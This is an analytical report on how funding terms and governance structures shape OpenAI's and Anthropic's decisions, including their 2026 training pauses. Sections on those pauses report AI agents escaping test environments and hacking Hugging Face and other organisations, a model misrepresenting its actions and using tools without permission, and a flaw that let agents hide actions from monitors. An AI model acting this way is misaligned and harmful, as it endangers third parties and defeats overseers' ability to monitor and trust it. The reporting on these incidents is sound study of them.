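A funder can influence a developer by setting conditions before it pays or by obtaining rights that continue after payment. The table shows the main methods and how long each one works.

| Method | What it lets the funder do | Does it work after the money is spent? |
|---|---|---|
| Tranches paid on fixed dates | Stop paying if the developer goes bankrupt or breaks the agreement | No |
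| Milestones | Hold back money until the developer reaches an agreed result | No |
| Exclusivity | Keep competitors from selling or hosting the developer's models | Yes, until the contract ends |
| Board seat | See plans early, question managers and vote on major decisions | Yes, while the funder keeps the seat |
| Votes | Help elect directors and approve mergers | Yes, while the funder keeps the shares |
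| Veto | Block listed decisions, such as a sale of the company | Usually until the company lists its shares |
| Refusing further money | Make the next funding round smaller or more expensive | Only if the developer needs more money |

A director must act for the company and not for whoever nominated them, which limits the control a funder gets from a board seat.

An investor's threat to withhold money is stronger when fewer others are willing to invest. Suppose a developer worth $1.25 trillion wants to raise $10 billion, and one investor's refusal forces it to accept a valuation 5 percent lower. It then sells 0.84 percent of the company instead of 0.80 percent, which costs its owners about $0.5 billion. If nobody else would invest, the refusal could bankrupt it. OpenAI is more vulnerable to this threat than Anthropic, which has a much larger known reserve. In October 2026, investors said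 that OpenAI needed capital for its infrastructure commitments and in case its listing was delayed again, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

### SoftBank's deadline for OpenAI

In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with up to $10 billion of that coming from other investors. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the first $10 billion was due in April. The second payment, in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had reorganised how it shared profits among its owners by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026, and $10 billion if it had not.

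This condition rewarded OpenAI for finishing the reorganisation on time, whatever it had to concede. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement and had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. All of them could ask for more as the deadline approached, because a refusal from any of them would have been expensive for OpenAI. It is unclear how much the deadline changed the outcome, since OpenAI wanted to reorganise anyway.

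OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. SoftBank's board had approved its final $22.5 billion on condition that the restructuring made a stock market listing possible, according to Verdict, citing The Information. SoftBank paid on 26 December, bringing its own contribution to $30 billion and its stake to about 11 percent, TechInformed reports. SoftBank can no longer withhold that money, but the condition had a lasting effect because OpenAI cannot easily return to its old structure.

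SoftBank dropped such milestones from its next investment. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out three payments of $10 billion each, due in April, July and October 2026 and subject only to customary closing conditions. Fixed dates give a developer more certainty, but the developer still depends on the funder's ability to pay. SoftBank borrowed the whole July payment, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026).

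### Amazon's conditions for OpenAI

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI at the end of March and another $35 billion later. During the negotiations, The Information reported that the $35 billion might depend on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). AGI has no agreed definition, but it roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can.

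Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026) confirms that the signed agreement included the listing condition. Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares when OpenAI listed in the United States or met "specified milestones", whichever came first. Amazon redacted the milestones, so the filing doesn't show whether reaching AGI was one of them.

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". This doesn't settle whether the Amazon deal had an AGI clause, though GeekWire took it as a sign that it didn't. Altman was describing deals that end with AGI, while the reported condition would have made Amazon pay more. The *Financial Times* later described the milestone as a major technical breakthrough, according to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*.

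The listing condition rewarded OpenAI for going public before the end of 2028, when Amazon's commitment would lapse. If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI also had a reason to claim it early. Amazon did not have to pay if OpenAI was bankrupt, if it had agreed to sell itself, or if the two companies' separate collaboration agreement had ended, so OpenAI could have lost the money when it needed it most.

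Amazon could also buy the shares early, at a fixed price of about $687.69 each. It did so, paying $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion by 31 July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had not listed, and 张 reports that OpenAI had not met the other condition either.

Amazon did not explain why it paid, though by waiting it could have kept the fixed price and its power to withhold the money. People familiar with the deal told the *Financial Times* that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, which allowed Amazon's cloud to serve OpenAI more freely. Amazon may have cared more about that access than about the milestones in the filing. It still has influence through its cloud contracts with OpenAI, which the February deal expanded by $100 billion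 over eight years.

### Microsoft's rights and the AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, under an agreement that covered only technology developed before AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract. Willison traces how the terms changed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. That definition measured commercial success, and OpenAI could meet it with a forecast before earning the profits.

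| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI alone | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | End with AGI | Last through 2032, even after AGI | Last through 2032 but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Full terms not public | End with verified AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
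| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Full terms not public | End once the panel verifies AGI | Last through 2030 whatever the technology does, up to a total cap |

The first column draws on Fortune (2025) and Willison, the second on OpenAI (2025) and the third on an announcement by Microsoft.

The original clause was meant to keep investors from controlling a technology that OpenAI thought should benefit everyone. But it also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early, and Fortune reports that this worried Microsoft. The expert panel made a premature declaration harder, although OpenAI still stood to gain from one. If OpenAI owed Microsoft 20 percent of $50 billion in annual revenue, for example, a verified declaration would have saved it $10 billion a year.

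The April 2026 terms removed that reward. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies. That is clearly true of the revenue payments, but the announcement doesn't say what happened to Microsoft's rights to research methods, so an AGI declaration might still end those rights before 2030.

Microsoft's exclusive rights influenced OpenAI for longer than its money did. Years after its first investments, Microsoft considered legal action over OpenAI's deal with Amazon because the deal might have breached Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. It never sued, but OpenAI had to renegotiate with Microsoft before Amazon would pay in full. Exclusivity gives a developer a reason to stay with one partner, even when another offers more compute or better terms.

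### OpenAI's profit cap and foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Any further profit would go to the non-profit, which controlled the company.

A cap on investors' returns makes extreme gambles less attractive to them. Suppose one plan returns 20 times their money for certain, and another has a 5 percent chance of returning 1,000 times and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the gamble is worth 50 times their money on average, so they may prefer it. With a cap of 100 times, the gamble is worth only 5 times their money on average, so they prefer the safe plan.

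In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped shares with ordinary shares, which have no limit on returns. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The law allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but rarely requires them to. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over a failure to balance these interests.

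The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 percent. It controls the company through its power to appoint and remove all of the company's directors, regardless of the size of its stake. The attorneys general also required the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding safety and security questions. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they would mostly be supervising themselves.

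Legal control can also fail. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Microsoft's money and compute made this threat credible, which mattered more than a vote would have. The board reinstated Altman within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

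### Anthropic's founders, trust and non-voting shares

Anthropic's structure protects its leaders from shareholders more thoroughly. The prospectus describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, 49.9 percent of ordinary votes in total |
| F | A company controlled by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of ordinary votes, with a single share |
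| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Google, Amazon and some others | Same financial rights as Class A but no votes |
| E | Employees | Votes on some special matters, with no financial rights |

Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the 50.1 percent of votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder also has about 1.6 percent of the votes through ordinary shares, Financial Express reports. If all seven agreed, they would control about 61 percent.

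Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust should have five independent trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. The trustees do not run the company, but they can replace directors who do not supervise it well. The founders' voting power covers the other board seats and most shareholder matters.

The trust may be less independent than its power over the board suggests. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thought the trust looked like a sound company supervisor but not a body focused on AI safety. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most founders have left, their special share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms. An outsider would then need more than one election to replace most of the shareholder-elected directors.

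Google and Amazon cannot use their Anthropic shares to vote against its founders. The shares regain votes when either company sells them, so a buyer could have more formal influence than Google or Amazon. Both companies still have influence through their contracts, because Anthropic depends on them for compute and sales. Lenders can also set conditions without owning shares.

These rules make it harder for shareholders to replace Anthropic's leaders, whether for delaying a profitable model or for releasing one too early. The founders also have a large financial interest in the company's success. Each kept about 240 million shares and options after the initial public offering, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, before the cost of exercising the options. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, they have pledged to give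 80 percent of their shares to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion at the same price.

### Money given for the sake of safety

Some funders have backed frontier developers mainly to make AI safer. In 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

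The grant was small by later standards but large for OpenAI at the time, at more than a fifth of the roughly $130 million the non-profit raised in donations. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year and voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. The grant may therefore have helped to bring people concerned about safety onto the board, but they lost their most important dispute with OpenAI's management.

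Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned about dangerous AI, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. The round raised $124 million, less than 0.1 percent of what the company had raised by June 2026, but without early money Anthropic might not have survived to raise the rest.

Supporters of funding by people who care about safety argue that a developer would otherwise take the money from someone who cares less. Early funders can influence whom the company hires and how it governs itself before its practices become fixed. They may also demand fewer control rights than a commercial investor would, which leaves cautious founders freer to slow down.

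Critics reply that the money pays for the same research that makes AI dangerous. It can also add a competitor to the race and make a developer look more trustworthy than it is. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, but their company became one of OpenAI's strongest rivals. In Jensen and colleagues' model, supporting a more cautious developer reduces the risk of disaster only under some conditions.

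A funder has the most influence when nobody else would provide the money, but that is also when its money speeds up the race most. If Anthropic could have raised the same $124 million elsewhere six months later, Tallinn's investment brought its work forward by at most about six months, but he had little power to impose conditions. If nobody else would have invested, he could have demanded more, but his investment also made it possible for another frontier developer to exist.

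Tallinn himself said in 2023 that a safety-focused company was welcome but that funding one also spread the technology further. After OpenAI's board crisis that year, he warned against relying on voluntary governance schemes like OpenAI's. He also signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. His comments carry some weight because he had a financial interest in defending the investment, but they don't show that it did more harm than good.

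### Compute in return for safety commitments

A supplier or government could offer cheaper compute to developers that keep specified safety commitments. Unlike a grant, a monthly discount continues to influence a developer after the first payment, because the supplier can withdraw it.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute, and its supplier offers a 5 percent discount if outside experts test each model before release. The discount is worth $500 million. If the tests cost $100 million and the delay costs $300 million in revenue, the developer gains $100 million by accepting. If the delay costs $900 million, it refuses. A discount of this size would pay for a short test but not for a long delay to fix a serious fault.

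The developer might also take the discount and secretly skip the tests, which would save it $400 million. If the only penalty is losing that year's $500 million discount, it gains by cheating unless the chance of being caught is above 80 percent. If it must also repay the discounts from the previous two years, the threshold falls to about 27 percent.

Cloud companies could do some of the checking. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that they keep records of large customers, verify some of those customers' activities and help enforce rules. Cloud companies can already measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but it is much harder for them to tell whether an experiment makes a model safer or only more capable, and many experiments do both. A commitment to devote a fixed share of compute to safety would therefore be easy to fake.

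Shavit proposed a more technical check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and inspectors could compare the records with the developer's account of the training run. The comparison could reveal a hidden or unusually large run, but a correctly reported run can still produce a dangerous model.

Suppliers also have conflicts of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose sales if they cut off a large customer, and they own shares in the developers they would be checking. Because they sell competing models, they could misuse confidential test results or apply the rules unfairly. A government institute would not lose sales, but its government might depend on the developer's models or want a national company to win.

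Independent evaluators would be a better choice if the developer could not choose or dismiss them. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as thezvi notes. A compute contract could require them to confirm simple facts, such as whether the agreed tests had finished before release and whether the evaluators had seen all the results, but judging whether the model was safe enough would be much harder.

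Public compute programmes are too small to influence frontier developers in this way, although they could set conditions for start-ups. Governments have more influence over leading developers when they control scarce electricity or land, as the US government did at the Ohio site. They could require safety tests before granting access. If they could not cut off the electricity later, they could no longer enforce the condition once the site was running, just as a funder cannot enforce a milestone after the last payment.

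## What developers did about safety as their funding grew

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made several public decisions about safety precautions that could cost them money. They gave up some precautions while raising billions, but took others that were expensive. A funding round doesn't necessarily cause the decisions that follow it, so the strength of each case as evidence depends on what else could explain the decision.

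### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI had plenty of money, since Microsoft had agreed that January to invest a reported $10 billion, but chips were scarce and OpenAI also needed them to serve ChatGPT's users.

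OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of compute. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, the team would receive 20 of them over four years, or 5 a year. If OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use every year after that, the team's share would fall from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent by the fourth year.

OpenAI apparently did not deliver even that. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never provided the promised compute and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it.

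This probably happened because customers and product research competed for the same chips and brought returns sooner. A lack of money can't explain it, because OpenAI's compute budget was growing fast. However, the evidence comes from anonymous sources and a manager who had just resigned. The team may also have lost influence because Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman the previous November.

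Outsiders could not check how many chips the team had, so OpenAI risked little beyond criticism by breaking its promise. This fits the prediction that outside demands improve only the precautions outsiders can check.

### Altman's dismissal and a pending share sale

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were then preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The sale would give employees cash for their shares but raise no money for OpenAI.

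The dismissal put the sale in doubt. Investors pressed the board to bring Altman back, and Reuters reported that some were considering legal action. Most employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. After the board reinstated him, the share sale went ahead at a valuation above $80 billion.

An employee who had planned to sell $2 million of shares might have received nothing if OpenAI had collapsed, and so had a strong reason to want Altman back. But many employees also admired him, and the board had told them very little about why it fired him. Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made threatening to leave less risky. The share sale probably strengthened the revolt, but it is impossible to tell whether the revolt would have succeeded without it.

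Whether the conflict was about safety is also disputed. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who voted to dismiss Altman, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are compatible, because a board can stop trusting what its chief executive tells it without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

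The case is good evidence that investors and employees can overturn the decision of a board with full legal control, but much weaker evidence that money made OpenAI's models less safe. It also complicates the prediction that a developer with more value to lose will take more care. OpenAI's rising value gave employees a reason to protect the company from the board, whether or not the board's decision would have made the models safer.

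### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. From 2023, the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards fell behind, but a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor and the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

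Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone. The company repeated this argument in June in an article by Jack Clark, another co-founder, and Marina Favaro of the Anthropic Institute. They wrote that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up, as quoted in The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ*.

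Whether a pause helps depends on how much of its lead the developer loses. In the earlier example of a careful developer racing a careless rival, the chance of avoiding a disaster was 82 percent, assuming only the winner could cause one. Suppose a pause raises the chance of avoiding a disaster from 90 to 99 percent if the careful developer wins, while the chance if its rival wins stays at 50 percent.

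| Careful developer's chance of winning after the pause | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|
| 75 percent | 87 percent |
| 65 percent | 82 percent |
| 40 percent | 70 percent |

The pause therefore backfires if the developer's chance of winning falls from 80 percent to below about 65 percent. But if either developer can cause a disaster whether or not it wins, the pause raises the chance of avoiding one from 45 to 49.5 percent, even if the careful developer loses its lead. Anthropic's argument is strongest if the greatest danger comes from whichever company gets ahead, and weaker if a developer that is behind can also cause a disaster.

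The argument also suits Anthropic commercially, because it would lose sales during a pause. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* raises a similar suspicion about the company's June call for the world to have the option of slowing AI development, because any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up. However, Mint judged that Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere.

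Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it changed the policy. There is no public evidence that its new investors asked for the change, though they had reason to dislike a rule that could stop the company from training new models. Anthropic announced the round on 12 February, while the old pledge was still in force. It was also facing pressure from the Pentagon to loosen its limits on military use of Claude.

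The case counts against the idea that richer developers make stronger commitments to caution. However, a developer can still pause without a pledge, as Anthropic did with some of its training six months after dropping its own.

### The interruptions of 2026

Both companies held back training or products in 2026, sometimes because their models had attacked outside computer systems. The table lists the main interruptions.

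| Month | Developer | What it stopped | How the interruption ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access returned in early July with reworked safeguards |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | The training resumed after two weeks; the largest run went ahead on 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | The pause in the training environments lasted several weeks |
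| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | Both resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November |

OpenAI's August pause followed an incident in July, when its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy.

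According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' capabilities outpaced safety. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models that OpenAI intended to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

At the time of the August pause, OpenAI was still receiving money from its March round and was not yet looking for the $30 billion it sought that autumn. By 6 November it had been in talks for "more than a month", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, which suggests that the talks began around late September. OpenAI therefore made its September decisions as it was preparing to ask for more money.

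In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

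Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, found other weaknesses when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They reported in October that agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

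### What the pauses cost OpenAI

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Two weeks of its planned $50 billion compute budget for 2026 come to about $1.9 billion. If the August pause left a tenth of that compute unused, OpenAI wasted about $190 million. The true cost could be lower if researchers used the chips for other work, or much higher if the pause delayed a valuable model.

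OpenAI's new monitoring system requires ongoing compute and staff time. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's activity takes about 20 percent as much compute as the activity itself, so monitoring $1 billion of activity would cost about $200 million. This commitment differs from the 20 percent it promised in 2023, which was for research on controlling more powerful models rather than for monitoring current ones. OpenAI also has a stronger commercial reason to pay for monitoring, because another escape could bring lawsuits and further interruptions.

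OpenAI spent more on monitoring while changing how it managed safety. The *Financial Times* reported in August that the company had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each kind of risk now reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. The company was also rewriting its safety policy as its models approached or reached the policy's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore change their own rules when these become burdensome, although OpenAI said its revision would strengthen safeguards.

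The pauses fit the prediction that cash-rich developers can afford to delay when they find a fault. Legal and political pressure may explain them equally well, since a short voluntary pause could cost a developer much less than a court order. By late September, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents.

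OpenAI's large compute bills did not prevent the pauses, but this is weak evidence against payment deadlines encouraging risk-taking, because the pauses lasted only weeks and OpenAI had raised a record sum that year. A developer about to run out of cash might behave differently.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Tests had found that the model misrepresented its actions more often than earlier versions and used outside tools without permission, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

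This is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up possible sales for safety while it wanted money from investors. A new model would have helped it show that it could keep up with Anthropic. But the decision also made commercial sense. Customers will pay for this kind of safety because they don't want an AI system that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also had other new products to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that it had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the previous week.

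OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training. On 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the replacement's capabilities and safety tests. Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new version, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out.

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). That implies a forecast of roughly $62 billion. If the $12 billion gap opened steadily over October and November, OpenAI took in about $1 billion less than it expected in those two months.

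The delay may explain some of this shortfall, but the *Journal's* sources blamed the cool reception of GPT-6.2. OpenAI's share of business spending, compared with Anthropic's, had risen to nearly 60 percent after GPT-6 launched in September. It later fell to the mid-30s, according to data from OpenRouter, a service that gives businesses access to many developers' models. Anthropic had released strong new models in the meantime, so OpenAI might have lost customers even if it had released GPT-6.1 on time.

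OpenAI's fundraising also disappointed. It had raised $11 billion by 6 November and $15 billion by 12 November, according to a CNBC report relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), and was still trying to complete the round in early December. Hindustan Times attributes the reduced goals to falling AI shares, worries about AI spending and possible new obstacles to data centres after the midterm elections, and does not mention the training pauses or the shelved model. Anthropic's valuation was also falling at the time. There is therefore no good evidence that investors punished OpenAI for being careful.

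Altman also gave safety as the reason for delaying OpenAI's stock market listing, saying on 29 September that the company would not rush to go public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). But a listing would also have required OpenAI to publish its finances. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion that had circulated in late September. Altman's reason may have been genuine, but the revenue figures gave OpenAI another reason to wait.

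### Anthropic's pauses before its IPO

Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, within weeks of raising $65 billion. Hindustan Times reports that the company restored access after reworking the models' safeguards and agreeing to work more closely with the US government on testing before release. Anthropic's revenue run rate still rose from about $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July, although it might have risen faster without the suspension.

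Anthropic's August pause followed its own security incidents. The company disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, it said it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, which gave it a reason to avoid another accident. It sold about 956 million new shares in its IPO at $83 each, for $79.4 billion before fees. If an accident had lowered the price by 10 percent, Anthropic would have received $7.9 billion less. A pause that removed a 5 percent chance of such an accident would have been worth about $0.4 billion in expected proceeds from the sale alone.

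A pending share sale can encourage or discourage caution. In August 2026 it gave Anthropic a financial reason to prevent accidents that investors would notice, while in 2023 it gave OpenAI employees a financial reason to want the board's decision reversed. The effect on safety depends on whether a precaution protects or threatens the share price, and investors may never notice some of the most important precautions.

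The break-ins explain the timing of the pause better than Anthropic's large reserve does, because the reserve was almost as large in June, before the company disclosed the break-ins. The pause also fits the idea that developers with large reserves can afford to wait.

### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. According to the journalist Andrew Moran, he argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well. In its prospectus the following month, Anthropic made clear that it would not slow frontier development on its own. The company, thezvi concludes, considers Amodei's plan useless unless the whole industry joins, except for the proposal to admit outside evaluators.

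According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic had also told investors that its business plan depended on AI that improves AI. In an updated filing, it said it might soon reach its internal threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". The company warned that models could then improve faster than it could develop and test safeguards, and admitted it had not always recognised such acceleration promptly.

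Anthropic said that none of its current models had crossed the threshold. It did not expect that Claude could safely design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and it was considering another change to its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep people in control.

Amodei's statement on the day Anthropic listed was much less conditional. He said the company would pace its own training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Hindustan Times also quotes him as saying that the IPO strengthened the company's resolve by improving its finances.

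These statements can both be true, since Anthropic could delay one unsafe model while continuing to push the frontier with others. They conflict if a rival is about to take the lead and Anthropic is not yet confident that its next model is safe. Under Amodei's promise, Anthropic would wait, but the February policy, as Semafor and Transformer described it, would no longer require it to.

The prospectus and the written policy are better guides to what Anthropic would do than Amodei's promise. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, and the policy at least describes when the company would pause. Amodei did not say how much confidence would be enough or who would decide, so it would be hard to prove that the promise had been broken.

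The prospectus is also an imperfect guide, because companies write prospectuses partly to limit their legal liability. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but thezvi thought the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. A company selling shares has reason to disclose that a disaster is possible, but also to avoid suggesting that it would give up much profit to prevent one.

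Anthropic's reserves and its founders' votes would allow it to keep Amodei's promise, so it could not easily blame a shortage of money if it released a model before it was confident in its safety. Customers, who tend to buy the newest models, and employees whose wealth depends on the share price could still put pressure on the company.

### Safety grades compared with funding

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade developers on their safety practices. The table shows each developer's overall grade in the institute's December 2025 index and its main source of funding.

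| Developer | Grade | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Outside investors, including $16.5 billion from two rounds in 2025 |
| OpenAI | C+ | Outside investors, including up to $40 billion from its 2025 round |
| Google DeepMind | C | Google's profits from other businesses |
| xAI | D | Outside investors |
| Z.ai | D | Chinese private and state-backed investors |
| Meta | D | Advertising profits |
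| DeepSeek | D | A Chinese hedge fund |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | Alibaba's profits from other businesses |

Developers with more money did not clearly get better safety grades. Google and Meta are both extremely profitable, but Google DeepMind received a C and Meta a D. Anthropic had much less money than OpenAI in 2025 but received the same grade. xAI could afford huge data centres but scored no better than DeepSeek, which had far fewer chips.

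Eight companies are too few to rule out a moderate link. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. With eight companies, it would have to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The grades also rely heavily on what companies publish or tell the institute, so a developer can improve its grade by disclosing more without making its models safer. The grades date from before the largest funding rounds and the incidents of 2026. Spending figures would be a useful check, but developers do not publish audited accounts of their safety spending. OpenAI's 20 percent figure for monitoring covers only one precaution, and a company with more dangerous models may need to spend more to stay equally safe.

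Comparing the same companies over time also can't show whether funding caused an increase in safety work, because model capabilities and political attention rose along with funding in 2026.

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training for a few weeks after similar incidents that happened within months of each other. OpenAI had made a large operating loss in 2025 and had not disclosed its reserves, while Anthropic was close to breaking even and had plenty of cash. Their similar responses suggest that the incidents mattered more than the difference in finances, although both companies had raised enough money that year to afford a short pause.
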